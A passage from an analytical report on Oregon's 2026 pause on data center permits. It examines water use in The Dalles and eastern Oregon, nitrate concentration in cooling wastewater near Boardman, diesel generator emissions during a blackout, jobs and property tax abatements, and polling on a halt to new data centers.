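| Google, The Dalles | 2025 | 550 million | 40 percent |
| Amazon, all of Oregon | 2025 | 242 million | |
| Several companies, Hillsboro | 2025 | 111 million | 1.76 percent |
| Meta, Prineville | 2024 | 70 million | |

These figures total a little under a billion gallons a year. The sum is rough because Amazon's figure is for water withdrawn, while Meta's is for water consumed, which mostly means evaporated. It also leaves out Apple and the parts of Hillsboro that another water district serves.

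A billion gallons is a small amount compared with what Oregon farms use. Cochran and colleagues equate Meta's 70 million gallons with the water used by 64 acres of alfalfa in Central Oregon. At that rate, all the data centers in the table use about as much as 900 acres of alfalfa, or less than one and a half square miles. Irrigation accounts for 78 percent of the water Oregonians use. Public water systems, which supply most data centers along with homes and other businesses, account for 9 percent.

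Amazon has also compared its water use to farming's, but loosely. Beau Schilz, who works on water strategy for the company, told the committee that a fully developed campus in eastern Oregon uses about 22 million gallons a year under the latest design. According to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 2* (2026), he also said that Amazon's water use was equivalent to a quarter of an irrigation pivot, the rotating sprinkler arm that waters a circle of crops. A typical pivot covers about 125 acres, so a quarter of one is roughly right for a single campus, but Amazon's total for the state would be closer to two whole pivots.

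Future campuses could be much larger. In an interview in *As new data centers are headed to Eastern Oregon* (Hernandez, 2026), Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action said that a site Amazon has bought near Boardman would draw a gigawatt of electricity. At Schilz's rate of about 9 million gallons of water a year per 100 megawatts, that site would use about 90 million gallons a year. Lay suspects that such rates are out of date for AI data centers.

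#### The Dalles

Google's data centers in The Dalles used 104 million gallons of water in 2012 and 355 million in 2021, when they accounted for 29 percent of the city's total. The 2021 figure became public only after the city fought in court for 13 months to keep it secret, according to WaterWatch's *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*. In 2024 Google used 434 million gallons, nearly a third of the total, Columbia Gorge News reported. Use rose another 27 percent in 2025.

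Most of this water is not returned after use. Cochran and colleagues put Google's consumption in 2024 at 361 million gallons, about as much as 3,700 of the city's households or 388 acres of cherries use in a year. Google cools its buildings there mainly by evaporation, whereas Amazon says it needs water for cooling in Oregon only about 7 percent of the year and uses outside air the rest of the time.

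The Dalles draws at least 80 percent of its water from the Dog River watershed on Mount Hood, where salmon and steelhead returns are poor, and wants to enlarge its reservoir there. Mayor Richard Mays said that Google was "not a factor in this at all," but the city's water plan sets aside at least a million gallons a day for an unnamed industrial user, about what Google was using, according to OPB's *As Google’s water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (2026). Mays later disputed the coverage. Ehrlich replied in *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate* (2026), pointing to a 2021 agreement that guarantees Google a certain amount of water each year for two new buildings. A customer taking 40 percent of the supply very likely affects how much storage the city needs, even if officials wanted a bigger reservoir before Google came.

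Google has paid for much of the extra capacity. It spent about $28.5 million on wells, reservoirs and other works, including a system that stores water underground in wet months for use in summer. The company transferred that system to the city in October 2025. It also gave up water rights from a closed aluminum smelter. City officials told the committee that data center revenue had held the 2025 increase in water rates to 7 percent instead of 35 percent.

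### Summer demand

Yearly totals understate the pressure on rivers, because data centers need the most cooling when there is the least water. Schilz said Amazon uses almost all of its water in Oregon between June and August. Amazon's 2025 total, spread evenly over those three months, would come to about 2.6 million gallons a day, four times the daily average for the year. Use would be higher on the hottest afternoons.

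Farmers and fish also need water in those months. Oregon has already allocated most of its summer surface water, especially in the east, and Gall's department rarely grants new rights to it. Data center companies therefore tend to buy from cities. Many cities hold old water rights that they have never fully used, and Oregon law lets them grow into those rights over decades. When a city uses more, less water may be left for farmers with newer rights and for the rights the state holds to keep water in streams for fish. Cochran and colleagues warn that more water may be allocated on paper than the river holds.

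Representatives of the Columbia River tribes told the committee that effects on a single stream can be severe even if the statewide total looks small. Trout Unlimited, a conservation group, shares that concern but said it was hard to prove that data centers had harmed fish, partly because many of the projects are new.

Storage can shift some of the demand to winter. Hermiston plans to pump treated Columbia River water underground from October to March and recover it in summer. Data center companies helped pay for the system, which can store 360 million gallons a year, more than Amazon withdrew statewide in 2025. The city has only just started, so the benefit is still mostly planned. Hillsboro has less of a problem, since its treatment capacity is 41.7 million gallons a day and demand peaks at around 30 million.

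Amazon also promises to be "water positive" by 2030, which means returning more water than its data centers use. Trellis' *Behind Amazon’s industry-leading water efficiency score* reports that the company is about 75 percent of the way there worldwide and is using more recycled water for cooling. The worldwide figure is of little use in judging Amazon's effect on eastern Oregon, because water saved in Virginia does not help the Umatilla River. Recycled water is also little used in Oregon, where most data centers use drinking water and Hillsboro requires its data centers to do so.

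The permit pause will save very little water, since it doesn't affect existing data centers, including Google's, and ends early in the first summer when it could reduce water use. At most, it delays the opening of later campuses by one cooling season, which would save about 22 million gallons at a large Amazon campus. Google finished one building in The Dalles in 2025 and planned to complete another in 2026. If DEQ had already permitted the generators for both buildings, water use in The Dalles will keep rising during the pause.

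A much larger figure in the debate counts the water consumed in generating a data center's electricity. For Meta's Prineville campus, that was 19 billion gallons in 2024, according to the company's data, about 270 times what the campus used directly. Much of this "embedded" water evaporates from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Those reservoirs would lose water whether or not Meta bought the power, so the figure is a poor guide to how much water use a new data center adds.

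### Nitrate in the Lower Umatilla Basin

The Lower Umatilla Basin has had too much nitrate in its groundwater for more than 30 years. Crops absorb nitrate, a form of nitrogen, from fertilizer and manure, and what they don't take up can wash through the soil into the aquifer, particularly in wet weather. Too much nitrate in drinking water is dangerous for infants, and long exposure can lead to cancer and thyroid disease, according to OPB's *Amazon to pay $20.5 million settlement over northeast Oregon nitrate pollution* (2026).

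Households with private wells bear most of the harm. Many of these families in Morrow and Umatilla counties are low-income and Latino. Lay says that thousands of people cannot drink the water in their homes. At the committee's March meeting, a member corrected a suggestion that nitrate had killed people in the area, noting that the Oregon Health Authority has not identified nitrate as the direct cause of any of those deaths.

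Most of the nitrate comes from farming. Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Columbia River Oregon Port Fined $2.1 Million By State For Nitrate Violations* gives this breakdown:

| Source | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Fertilizer on irrigated fields | 70 percent |
| Dairy and cattle farms | 20 percent |
| Food processors' wastewater used for irrigation | 5 percent |
| Septic systems and other sources | 5 percent |

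The table has no separate row for data centers. Those near Boardman share the Port of Morrow's disposal system with the food processors, so most of their contribution probably belongs in the third row.

#### Thirty years of weak regulation

DEQ declared the basin a groundwater management area in 1990, according to Capital Press' *WATER WORRIES*. The area covers about 550 square miles. A committee of officials, industry representatives and environmentalists recommended voluntary measures, and in 2020 it reported that nitrate levels were "going up more than they're going down," according to La Grande Observer's *Water worries*. DEQ published its next full analysis in January 2025. *Oregon’s nitrate ground pollution became notably worse in past 10 years* (Haas, 2025) reported that the problem had grown since the previous analysis in 2012.

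For years, the Port of Morrow spread too much wastewater in winter, when crops could not use the nitrogen. DEQ could have made the port remove nitrogen first or imposed heavy penalties, but for years it did neither, according to InvestigateWest's *Water contamination worsened as DEQ went easy on Port of Morrow*. The agency eventually fined the port $2.1 million. Shannon Davis, a DEQ regional administrator, admitted that the agency "could have been doing a much better job" with the sites it regulates.

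Kotek herself has put jobs ahead of groundwater here. In January 2025 she declared a state of emergency that let the port spread nitrate-rich wastewater through the end of February, in a season when its permit normally forbids it. OPB (2025) reported that the port was about to run out of storage and would otherwise have had to turn away wastewater from food processors and other businesses.

#### How cooling concentrates nitrate

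A data center does not need to add any nitrate to send out water with far more of it per gallon than it took in. Lay compares the process to boiling down sugar syrup. It works like this:

1. The data center takes in water that already contains nitrate, from a city system or from wells.
2. Part of the water evaporates as it cools the building. The nitrate stays behind.
3. The operator drains the remaining water before minerals clog the equipment.
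4. The port collects it and spreads it on fields, where some of the nitrate may reach the groundwater again.

The increase in nitrate concentration depends on how much water evaporates. Cochran and colleagues write that cooling systems of this kind can evaporate up to 80 percent of the water. If 1,000 gallons go in and 800 evaporate, the remaining 200 gallons hold all the nitrate, at five times the original concentration.

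Lay's best example is PDX90, an Amazon data center in the middle of Boardman that uses city drinking water. In July 2025 that water contained about 4.26 milligrams of nitrate per liter. In August the water leaving PDX90 contained five times as much, or about 21 milligrams per liter, twice the federal limit for drinking water. Lay acknowledged that the two samples were taken a month apart and may not have been the same water, but a fivefold increase is what one would expect from the arithmetic.

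The total amount of nitrate doesn't change. In the example above, the 1,000 gallons that go in and the 200 that come out each contain about 16 grams. So Amazon could be adding no nitrate, as it says, while its wastewater is much more concentrated than its supply, as its critics say. The effect on groundwater depends on whether the port spreads more nitrogen on a field than the crop can absorb.

#### How much of it comes from data centers

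No one appears to have measured the data centers' share, but Amazon's water use gives a rough upper limit. If all the water Amazon withdrew in Oregon in 2025 had contained as much nitrate as PDX90's supply, it would have held about 4 tons of nitrate. Some of the basin's wells are more contaminated than Boardman's drinking water, but even at ten times the concentration, the total would be around 40 tons. InvestigateWest reports that hundreds of tons of excess nitrogen left the port's industrial operation over the years. Much of the nitrate in Amazon's water was also already in the basin, so pumping it up and spreading it again adds less to the problem than fresh fertilizer does.

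The timing probably favors Amazon too. The company uses nearly all its cooling water in summer, when crops are growing, and the port did much of its damage in winter. But the port stores wastewater in lagoons, so water that data centers send it in September could take up space it needs in January.

The dispute became national news in November 2025, when Rolling Stone and the Food and Environment Reporting Network linked the cooling of Amazon's data centers to the nitrate crisis. *Investigation links Amazon data centers to worsening nitrate crisis in Oregon* (2025), on the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's website, went further and said data centers can "poison" drinking water. Several Morrow County residents had sued over the contamination in February 2024. Amazon agreed in March 2026 to pay $20.5 million but denied the allegations. The residents' lawyers are also suing the port,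 Portland General Electric, and several farms and food processors, according to Daily Tidings' *Nitrate Contamination in Eastern Oregon Drinking Water Leads to $20.5 Million Settlement*. A settlement is weak evidence for either side, since a company may pay to end a case it expects to win.

Better evidence would require routinely sampling the water entering and leaving each data center and measuring its volume. DEQ's Kucinski told the committee he did not know of a universal requirement to test data centers' wastewater. Cities usually report only the combined discharge from their treatment plants. The committee's final report proposes monthly disclosure of how much water each data center takes in, consumes and returns (McNamara, 2026, *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half*). Those volumes would not settle the nitrate question without measurements of what is in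 the water.

#### What the pause does for groundwater

The pause does not change the existing pollution. Farms and dairies need no new DEQ permit to continue their current practices, and data centers already connected to the port can keep sending it wastewater. The pause does prevent some growth, but by the rough figures above, a campus that uses 22 million gallons of water would discharge less than half a ton of nitrate a year if its supply resembled Boardman's.

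Changing the water source could do more. Amazon is paying $235 million of the $245 million cost of new plants that will treat Columbia River water for the city of Umatilla and the Port of Morrow. Chowdhry reports in *Amazon* that data centers will use about 5 percent of the plants' capacity. River water generally contains much less nitrate than water from the basin's polluted wells, so the cooling systems would have less nitrate to concentrate, but the region would take more water from the river.

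The pause could even delay an improvement in how Hermiston handles data center wastewater. The city has been working with DEQ on a way to reuse some of it, possibly in irrigation canals. If reuse requires a change to the city's wastewater permit, DEQ might have to treat that as a change "to accommodate data centers" and stop work on it.

### Generator exhaust

Data centers' generators cause little pollution in an ordinary year, but those at the 14 Amazon campuses in the Lower Umatilla Basin could cause a great deal during a long blackout.

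Under the 100-ton limit on nitrogen oxides, the 14 campuses can emit just under 1,400 tons a year combined, but they probably emit less than a tenth of that. Ehrlich estimated that all 14 would emit about 9 tons an hour in a blackout. At that rate, Amazon's 12 hours of running a year would produce roughly 110 tons. The true figure may be lower because operators do much of their testing at low power.

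DEQ's greenhouse gas records also suggest that operators run the generators very little. Any facility that emits more than 2,500 metric tons of greenhouse gases a year must report to the agency, and Loyd told the committee that every data center in Oregon was below that level in 2025. A gallon of ordinary diesel produces about 10 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so none of them can have burned much more than 250,000 gallons, compared with the roughly 700,000 that permits typically allow a campus.

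#### A regional blackout

The 9 tons an hour would be about twice what all the vehicles on Oregon's roads emit in the same time, or as much as 38,000 semi-trucks emit. At that rate, half a day without power would release as much as a full year of testing, along an approximately 30-mile stretch of small towns. Ehrlich based this estimate on the generators listed in Amazon's permits and on projections by a consultancy and a group that campaigns for cleaner data centers. Amazon told her its own numbers were much lower but did not explain them, and it did not challenge the arithmetic in her final version.

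Amazon challenges the scenario because it would require the whole territory of Umatilla Electric Cooperative to lose power at once, which the company says has never happened in the utility's 89 years. Two weeks after Amazon said so, a wildfire cut power across the entire territory of a neighboring cooperative for about an hour. Ehrlich reported that regional planners expect more than 700 hours of potential power failures a year in the Northwest by 2034. These failures would not necessarily black out the whole region, since utilities that run short usually cut off some customers at a time, but they make heavy use of the generators more likely than the past 89 years would suggest.

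The federal government could also order data centers to run their generators while the grid is still working. Five times in 2026, the Department of Energy used emergency powers to let data centers elsewhere in the country run on diesel and leave more grid power for everyone else. Those orders overrode local pollution limits. Most Oregon permits forbid this use, but a similar order for the Northwest could override them.

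#### What people would breathe

Diesel exhaust is a carcinogen, and it contains fine particles that can enter the bloodstream and raise the risk of heart attacks and lung disease. Severe effects can occur within a day of exposure. The cancer risk comes mainly from long exposure, so in a blackout lasting hours or days, the more immediate risk is to people who already have asthma or heart disease.

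How bad the air would get in Boardman or Hermiston is unknown. Ehrlich's estimate covers what leaves the exhaust pipes, but what residents breathe would also depend on the wind, the height of the exhaust stacks and the distance to their homes. DEQ has not modeled a blackout across the basin, though Washington state tracks and models diesel pollution where data centers cluster. Shaolei Ren, an engineering professor at the University of California, Riverside, who studies data centers' health effects, called the pollution "a risk we have to understand."

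Air quality does not seem to have been a leading reason for the pause. The advisory committee put air quality on its agenda only in July, after Ehrlich had contacted the governor's office about her story.

#### Old generators and new ones

Amazon says it will equip all its new data centers with generators that have pollution controls, which can cut emissions by about 90 percent. Four of its campuses in the basin already have some of these generators. The company did not say whether it would replace its older generators.

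The case for stopping new permits is weaker if new campuses have full emission controls on their generators. Ehrlich estimates that an average Amazon campus in the basin would emit about 0.64 tons of nitrogen oxides an hour in a blackout. A campus of the same size with full controls would emit about 0.06 tons. Ten new campuses with these controls would together emit roughly as much as one existing campus, and fitting controls to two existing campuses would more than offset the emissions from all ten.

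The pause does not affect the 3,700 megawatts of generators at Amazon's existing campuses. It keeps the risk from growing for nine months, and that growth would be substantial if companies were still installing generators without controls. Not every company has made Amazon's promise. California, Virginia, Illinois and Washington have strictly limited the use of uncontrolled generators at data centers. A similar rule in Oregon would address the exhaust from new campuses without stopping them, and if it also covered existing generators, it would reduce the danger the basin already faces.

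## Counting the cost in jobs, investment and local revenue

Opponents of the permit pause say Oregon will lose thousands of jobs and billions of dollars in investment because of it. Most of their figures are for what would happen if companies abandoned their projects, but the pause only makes companies wait until July 2027. The City of Umatilla's figures are the most specific and the smallest.

| Who made the estimate | What is at stake | Period | Lost or delayed |
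|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, October 2026 | Thousands of construction jobs, hundreds of on-site jobs, billions of dollars in investment | Not given | Jobs lost, investment halted |
| City of Umatilla, October 2026 | $2.5 million in tax payments | Each year | Delayed, perhaps for two years or longer |
| City of Umatilla, October 2026 | $12 million in water works | Once | Possibly cancelled |
| City of Umatilla and Umatilla County, November 2026 | More than $1.2 billion in private investment | Not given | At risk of going elsewhere |

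### Amazon's job figures

Shannon Kellogg, a vice president of Amazon Web Services, said the pause would "eliminate thousands of construction jobs, hundreds of onsite operational jobs" and halt billions of dollars in planned investment, The Corvallis Advocate reported. Kellogg also complained to OPB that Kotek had acted abruptly, without properly consulting the workers, businesses and local governments affected.

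The preliminary results that Wirkkala and Ferreira presented in July allow a rough test of the job figures. They are estimates for the whole industry and, as McNamara pointed out, don't measure the effect of the pause.

| | Direct jobs | Direct labor income | Jobs including suppliers and household spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running data centers | 2,630 | $622 million | 10,400 |
| Building them, in an average recent year | 3,900 | $980 million | 10,500 |

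If the pause had stopped all data center construction in Oregon for 265 days, it would have delayed about 2,800 person-years of direct work. The true figure must be lower, because companies that already have permits can keep building. Amazon could still reach "thousands" by counting suppliers, or by counting all the work on its projects rather than nine months of it. Wirkkala and Ferreira estimate that building one typical hyperscale facility supports 1,200 jobs, counting the effects of suppliers and household spending.

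The construction figures may also include many people who are not builders. Labor income of $980 million for 3,900 jobs is about $250,000 a job, which is very high for construction work. Server manufacturing accounts for roughly a third of the total economic impact of construction, which may explain some of the difference.

Amazon's figure of "hundreds" of on-site jobs is harder to account for. Eastern Oregon's 70 operating facilities employ 2,205 people, or about 32 each. Companies have planned or begun nine more there, which would employ about 280 people at that rate. The figure is plausible if Amazon counts most of the region's planned facilities as lost, or if it has larger plans that the researchers' database doesn't include.

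Labor income at operating data centers averages about $236,000 a job, including benefits. Albertine and Held (2026), in *Governor's Data Center Advisory Committee*, give a similar average of $213,000 but a much higher total of 7,600 direct jobs. They work for Business Oregon, the state's economic development agency, which may have counted everyone in the data processing industry, including staff at companies that don't run data centers. The ECOnorthwest team counted only the people who operate the sites.

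The Data Center Coalition has warned that the hold on highway fiber permits would discourage long-term investment, but it has not estimated by how much. The argument applies at least as well to DEQ's permits, since a company may already have spent more than a year on a toxics review. It also has some independent support. Ellen Harpel, who founded the consultancy Smart Incentives, told the advisory committee that fast permitting is a major attraction of Loudoun County, Virginia, because developers care so much about speed (Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee, *Data Center Advisory Committee Session 5*, 2026).

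### Which places depend on data centers

Data center operations account for about 0.2 percent of Oregon's jobs and 0.5 percent of its wages. In the eastern half of the state, they account for 1.2 percent of jobs and 4.6 percent of wages. A few counties depend on the industry far more heavily.

| County | Data centers' share of jobs | Property tax they pay | Share of all property tax |
|---|---|---|---|
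| Morrow | About 15 percent | $22.96 million | About 32 percent |
| Washington | About 0.09 percent | $20.58 million | About 1.2 percent |

Wirkkala and Ferreira estimate that the industry pays about $60 million a year in property tax statewide, excluding fees and negotiated payments. The Washington County figure may be too low, since the City of Hillsboro reports that data centers were taxed $61.1 million in 2025 in that city alone (Megaw, 2026, *Major Oregon Data Center Lawsuit Challenges Hillsboro Tax Breaks Worth Millions*). It is unclear why the county and Hillsboro figures differ so much.

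The pause doesn't affect data centers already operating, so those in Morrow County will go on employing people and paying tax. The county would be in serious trouble if they closed, but the pause threatens only its growth, and most of the planned growth is elsewhere. Projects that companies have planned or begun would add 80 percent to data center floor space in western Oregon and only 12 percent in the east.

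Much of the delayed construction could therefore be around Hillsboro, where data centers are a tiny part of the economy and the city has itself blocked new applications. Morrow and Umatilla counties have fewer planned facilities, but each one matters more to them.

A break in construction could also do more harm in eastern Oregon than one would expect from the number of projects. The advisory committee noted in September that companies expand their campuses over many years, which gives builders and engineers fairly continuous work. A crew that finishes a building during the pause may not have another to start.

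### Umatilla's emergency declaration

The Umatilla City Council declared an emergency on 20 October "due to the threat of widespread financial loss." City Manager Dave Stockdale argued that the city should not have to wait for companies to abandon their investments before acting, OPB reported. Councilors hoped the declaration would persuade Kotek to reverse her decision, rally other data center communities or help prepare for legal action.

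The city's estimates cover $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure that developers would pay for. Megaw (2026) reports in *Eastern Oregon City Warns Data Center Freeze Could Cost Homeowners Tax Relief* that the city faces no immediate budget shortfall. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Oregon city declares state of emergency over data center ban* that Stockdale has ruled out bankruptcy.

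Part of the expected money would help homeowners in the City of Umatilla pay for a new police station. Voters approved a bond that property owners repay through their taxes, and the city promised households an annual credit equal to their bond payments. It expects industrial developers to help fund the credit. If that money arrives late, the city will have to find it elsewhere or let homeowners cover the payments for a time. Parks and street projects could also be delayed.

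Umatilla has four data center projects in progress. One is about two-thirds of the way through permitting, another is halfway, and two are still under contract. Since DEQ stops work on an application only when it reaches public comment, the project furthest along could lose several months, but the two under contract might not have been ready for permits before July anyway.

The city nevertheless says the effects could last two years or longer. That is hard to explain by the pause alone, but the effects could last that long if a company loses its place in line for contractors or electrical equipment, or if it waits for the Legislature's new rules before committing money.

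The $12 million for water works is also hard to count as a simple loss, because the published figures don't separate works needed only to supply new data centers from works that residents would have used too. The city loses a benefit if it goes without the second kind, but it doesn't need the first kind if the data centers don't come.

Umatilla also warned that the school district, fire district, hospital district and county could suffer. The effect on schools' everyday budgets should be small. Tricia Mooney, Hermiston's school superintendent, told the advisory committee that Oregon pools school money and distributes it per student, so when a district collects more locally, the state contributes less. But local taxpayers repay school construction bonds. In Boardman, a data center company is covering more than 80 percent of a $240 million school bond.

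At the October meeting, resident Mary Cahill wondered whether Umatilla had become too reliant on data center money. The declaration is some evidence that it has, since the city had begun to plan around payments from projects that did not yet have permits.

#### The $1.2 billion under negotiation

In November the city and Umatilla County asked a court to lift the pause. Their petition lists more than $1.2 billion in private investment at risk, all of it still under negotiation, OPB reported. That figure comes from parties trying to persuade a judge that they are suffering harm. The headline on Udinmwen's article gives $5 billion in threatened private funding, but the basis for that figure is unclear.

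A company's investment includes servers and other equipment that it may buy from outside Oregon. Wirkkala and Ferreira estimate that building a typical hyperscale facility adds $212 million to the state's economy, including the effects on suppliers and household spending. Neither sum is public revenue, and the amount local governments receive depends mostly on the tax deal they negotiate.

### How property tax abatements work

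An abatement reduces the tax on new buildings, machinery and equipment for a set number of years. The company receives no cash, and it still pays tax on the land and on anything it already owned. Local governments negotiate the terms within state rules. Albertine and Held summarized the three programs that data centers use:

| Program | Length | Exemption | Yearly tax data centers avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
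| Standard enterprise zone | 3 years at most for data centers | Full | $39.1 million |
| Long-term rural enterprise zone | Up to 15 years | Full | $233.6 million |
| Strategic Investment Program | 15 years | Partial | $32 million, after some payments in return |

The Legislature has closed only the first program to new data centers. Eight companies submitted 17 applications in Hillsboro before it did. Megaw reported that the land use group 1000 Friends of Oregon and its allies sued in June over the approval of those applications.

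In return for an abatement, a company usually agrees to provide fees, local projects or both. School districts charge a school support fee of 15 to 30 percent of the avoided tax. Cities may negotiate for community service fees, roads, fire equipment or water systems. Prineville also collects $10 million to $12 million a year in electricity franchise fees, up from about $360,000 a year before the data centers came, according to its city manager, Steve Forrester.

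A company generally has to create only one job or increase its existing workforce in the zone by 10 percent, whichever is more. The long-term rural program also requires wages of 130 percent of the county average, which data centers can easily meet. If a company breaks the terms, the county assessor can cancel the exemption and sometimes recover past taxes.

Jim Doherty, the former Morrow County commissioner, objects to companies presenting these payments as generosity. He told Sierra that it is "not philanthropy" when a company pays a tenth of its taxes and then gives the community another tenth.

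#### What the abatements are worth

The three amounts in Albertine and Held's table add up to about $305 million a year. Critics give higher totals. Jody Wiser of the campaign group Tax Fairness Oregon told the advisory committee that data centers' property tax breaks were worth about $450 million this year. The campaign page *Share Your Priorities for Data Centers in Oregon* (2026) puts them at nearly $500 million.

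The state's total is probably too low. Local estimates cited by Megaw put Hillsboro's tax breaks alone at $117 million to $125 million a year, about three times what the state's table shows for all standard enterprise zones. The state may have used figures from an earlier year, before some of Hillsboro's newest buildings received exemptions. Substituting the Hillsboro estimate raises the total to about $385million, which closes more than half the gap with Wiser's figure. The $32 million for the last program is also what remains after deducting some payments, so the tax avoided before those payments is higher.

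Some of this cost falls on people far from any data center. Bend Source's *Prineville wants more out of its next data center deal* cites research by Good Jobs First, a group that tracks corporate subsidies, which found that tax exemptions in the Crook County School District had grown from $10 million to $29 million. These exemptions only weakly affect the district's own budget, for the reason Mooney gave. When a town gives up school tax, taxpayers across Oregon make up much of the difference.

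These totals don't show how much Oregon would collect if it ended the abatements, because some companies might then build elsewhere. Wiser believes most would still come. Forrester thinks tax breaks helped close Prineville's first deals, but he wants the state to use its stronger position to demand more up front. Business Oregon's staff said companies don't disclose how much the incentives matter to them. The advisory committee has since proposed halving the tax breaks, which suggests it doubts that companies need the full amount.

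### One data center in The Dalles

Google's newest data center in The Dalles is worth about $1.2 billion, close to the sum that Umatilla says is under negotiation. An abatement under the Strategic Investment Program caps its taxable value at $100 million for 15 years, according to Columbia Community Connection's *Critics Question Google Tax Breaks as New Data Center Delivers $9.8M Locally*.

| Item | Amount for 2025 |
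|---|---|
| Tax at the same rate on the full $1.2 billion | About $18.6 million |
| Tax Google paid on the capped value | $1.55 million |
| Tax forgone | About $17 million |
| Community service fee, at its yearly cap | $2.5 million |
| Total local contribution | $9.8 million |

The service fee is 25 percent of the tax Google saves, up to a cap. Without the cap, the fee would be about $4.3 million, so the cap saves Google another $1.8 million. If the $9.8 million includes the tax and the fee, other payments account for about $5.8 million, and some of those may not recur every year.

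By these figures, local governments received roughly half of what they would have collected under full taxation. The true share may be somewhat higher because Oregon often taxes property on less than its market value.

The number of jobs at this building is not public. If it employs 32 people, the average for eastern Oregon, the forgone tax is more than $500,000 per job each year. Subtracting everything Google paid in return lowers that to about $280,000. A TikTok data center in Hillsboro saves $5.6 million a year in taxes and employs 11 local workers, according to *Share Your Priorities for Data Centers in Oregon*. That is also about $500,000 per job, before subtracting any payments in return.

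The abatement is an expensive way to create these jobs, but it looks better for a town that mainly wants revenue, since $9.8 million is far more than an empty lot would bring in. That is why Umatilla objects to a delay even though its data centers pay much less than the full tax.

### Delay and permanent loss

The cost of the pause depends heavily on whether companies eventually build, as Umatilla's $2.5 million a year shows. Suppose the payments would last 15 years from when the data centers open, and the city values money 5 percent less for each year it has to wait.

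| What happens | Payments missed during the wait | Loss in today's money |
|---|---|---|
| Projects open 265 days late | $1.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Projects open two years late | $5 million | $2.4 million |
| Companies cancel and nobody replaces them | $37.5 million over 15 years | $26 million |

In the first two cases, the city still gets all 15 years of payments, but later. It may have a budget shortfall until then, which is why the council will worry more about the middle column than the last one. But a permanent loss would cost almost 30 times as much as a 265-day delay. If the pause created a 4 percent chance of driving companies away, the expected loss would about equal the cost of the delay, and a higher chance would make it larger.

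The pause affects construction workers differently from the city. An electrician who is out of work for nine months doesn't get those wages back when the project resumes, even if the total amount of work is the same. Some will find other jobs, and others may leave the area.

The clearest postponement so far is Amazon's proposed data center near Boardman, which was waiting for its air permit when Kotek wrote to DEQ. Umatilla's four projects and the investment under negotiation are at risk of delay. As of mid-November, neither OPB nor Megaw had reported that any company had cancelled a project or moved one to another state because of the pause.

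If a company cancels a project, it may be hard to tell whether the pause was the reason. In August, before Kotek ordered it, S&P Global noted that many large planned expansions in Oregon showed no sign of construction. Data centers served by Portland General Electric began paying almost 30 percent more for electricity in July. New data centers also cannot get standard enterprise zone tax breaks, possibly until fall 2027 or later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. A Hillsboro developer who wants that tax break may have reason to wait longer than the pause requires.

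## Public opinion, campaigners and the governor's race

Before Kotek ordered the pause, Oregon Public Broadcasting commissioned a poll of people likely to vote in the state. Almost two in three wanted to ban data centers temporarily, and over 70 percent did not want one near where they live. OPB's *Amazon, data centers and the race for Oregon governor* (2026) reported these figures on 13 October, the day the permit pause became public.

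### What the polls measured

The figures almost certainly come from a September survey of 915 likely voters that DHM Research, a nonpartisan Oregon firm, conducted for the broadcaster. OPB (2026) gives the survey's margin of error as 3.24 percentage points. If the figures do come from this survey, the respondents answered before Kotek wrote to DEQ, and their answers are about a ban in general, not her order.

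A July poll by the same firm shows more clearly who holds these views. DHM Research's *Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026) asked people whether they supported or opposed a proposal to "place a temporary halt on new AI data center construction." Sixty-six percent supported it, most of them strongly. DHM contacted people from the list of registered voters by phone and text message, and set quotas so that the sample matched the electorate by age, gender, race, education, region and party.

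| Survey | When | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHM Research | 23–28 July 2026 | 600 registered voters, margin of error 4 points | 66 percent for a halt, 25 percent against |
| OPB | September 2026 | 915 likely voters, margin of error 3.24 points | Nearly two-thirds for a temporary ban |
| Advisory committee | Before the OPB poll | Unclear | "Widespread opposition" to new data centers |

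The first two surveys are meant to represent Oregon voters, but the third, by the advisory committee, may not be. OPB mentions it in only one sentence. The committee took comments on its September paper through an online form that anyone could fill in. If it ran its survey the same way, respondents were probably the people who cared most about data centers, and the results can't be generalized to the whole state.

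DHM Research's *DHM Oregon Pulse Survey* (2026), the detailed tables from the July poll, breaks down the answers:

| Group | Respondents | For a halt | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 192 | 77 percent | 17 percent |
| Republicans | 144 | 51 percent | 39 percent |
| Other and unaffiliated voters | 264 | 67 percent | 23 percent |
| Portland's three counties | 253 | 66 percent | 25 percent |
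| Willamette Valley | 160 | 70 percent | 22 percent |
| Rest of the state | 188 | 64 percent | 27 percent |

Support differs more by party than by region. The sample included 144 Republicans, for a margin of error of about 8 points, so it is uncertain whether a majority of Republicans support a halt. Among women, 73 percent were in favor, compared with 59 percent of men.

The regional figures are too coarse to show whether eastern Oregonians agree with Portlanders. "Rest of the state" includes the coast, southern Oregon and everything east of the Cascades. Morrow County has about 12,000 people, so a statewide sample of 600 would include roughly two of them. The poll therefore can't show what people think in the counties where Amazon has most of its data centers.

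DHM asked about "AI" data centers, while Kotek's order covers all kinds, and few if any of Oregon's are known to be dedicated to AI. The word may have raised support for a halt somewhat. Among people with a negative view of AI, 81 percent wanted a halt, compared with 40 percent of those with a positive view. However, OPB got a similar result when it asked about data centers.

The halt question also didn't mention lost jobs or tax revenue. Support might have been lower if it had, but probably not by much. When DHM asked about tax breaks to attract data centers "and the construction and tech jobs they bring," 73 percent were still opposed.

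### Where Kotek and Drazan stood

Kotek, a Democrat, was running for a second term against Christine Drazan, a Republican state senator she had narrowly beaten in 2022. Neither candidate had a very clear position on data centers for most of the campaign, according to *Why data centers are suddenly in the middle of Oregon governor's race* (Dake and VanderHart, 2026).

Kotek began the year on friendlier terms with the industry. During the 2026 legislative session, she reversed course on an economic package that would have given more companies access to enterprise zone tax breaks. After a backlash, she backed the bill that closed the standard zones to new data centers, according to OPB's *Data centers emerge as new flashpoint between Kotek, Drazan* (2026). Her tone was much harsher by August, when she endorsed local moratoriums. Her campaign's statement, *Governor Tina Kotek Supports Moratoriums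 on Data Center Development* (Tina for Oregon), quotes her as saying that data center companies were "taking Oregon out to an expensive dinner" and leaving everyone else with the bill.

In a television interview that summer, Kotek said she thought Oregon should have more data centers "over time" if the state could get the terms right.

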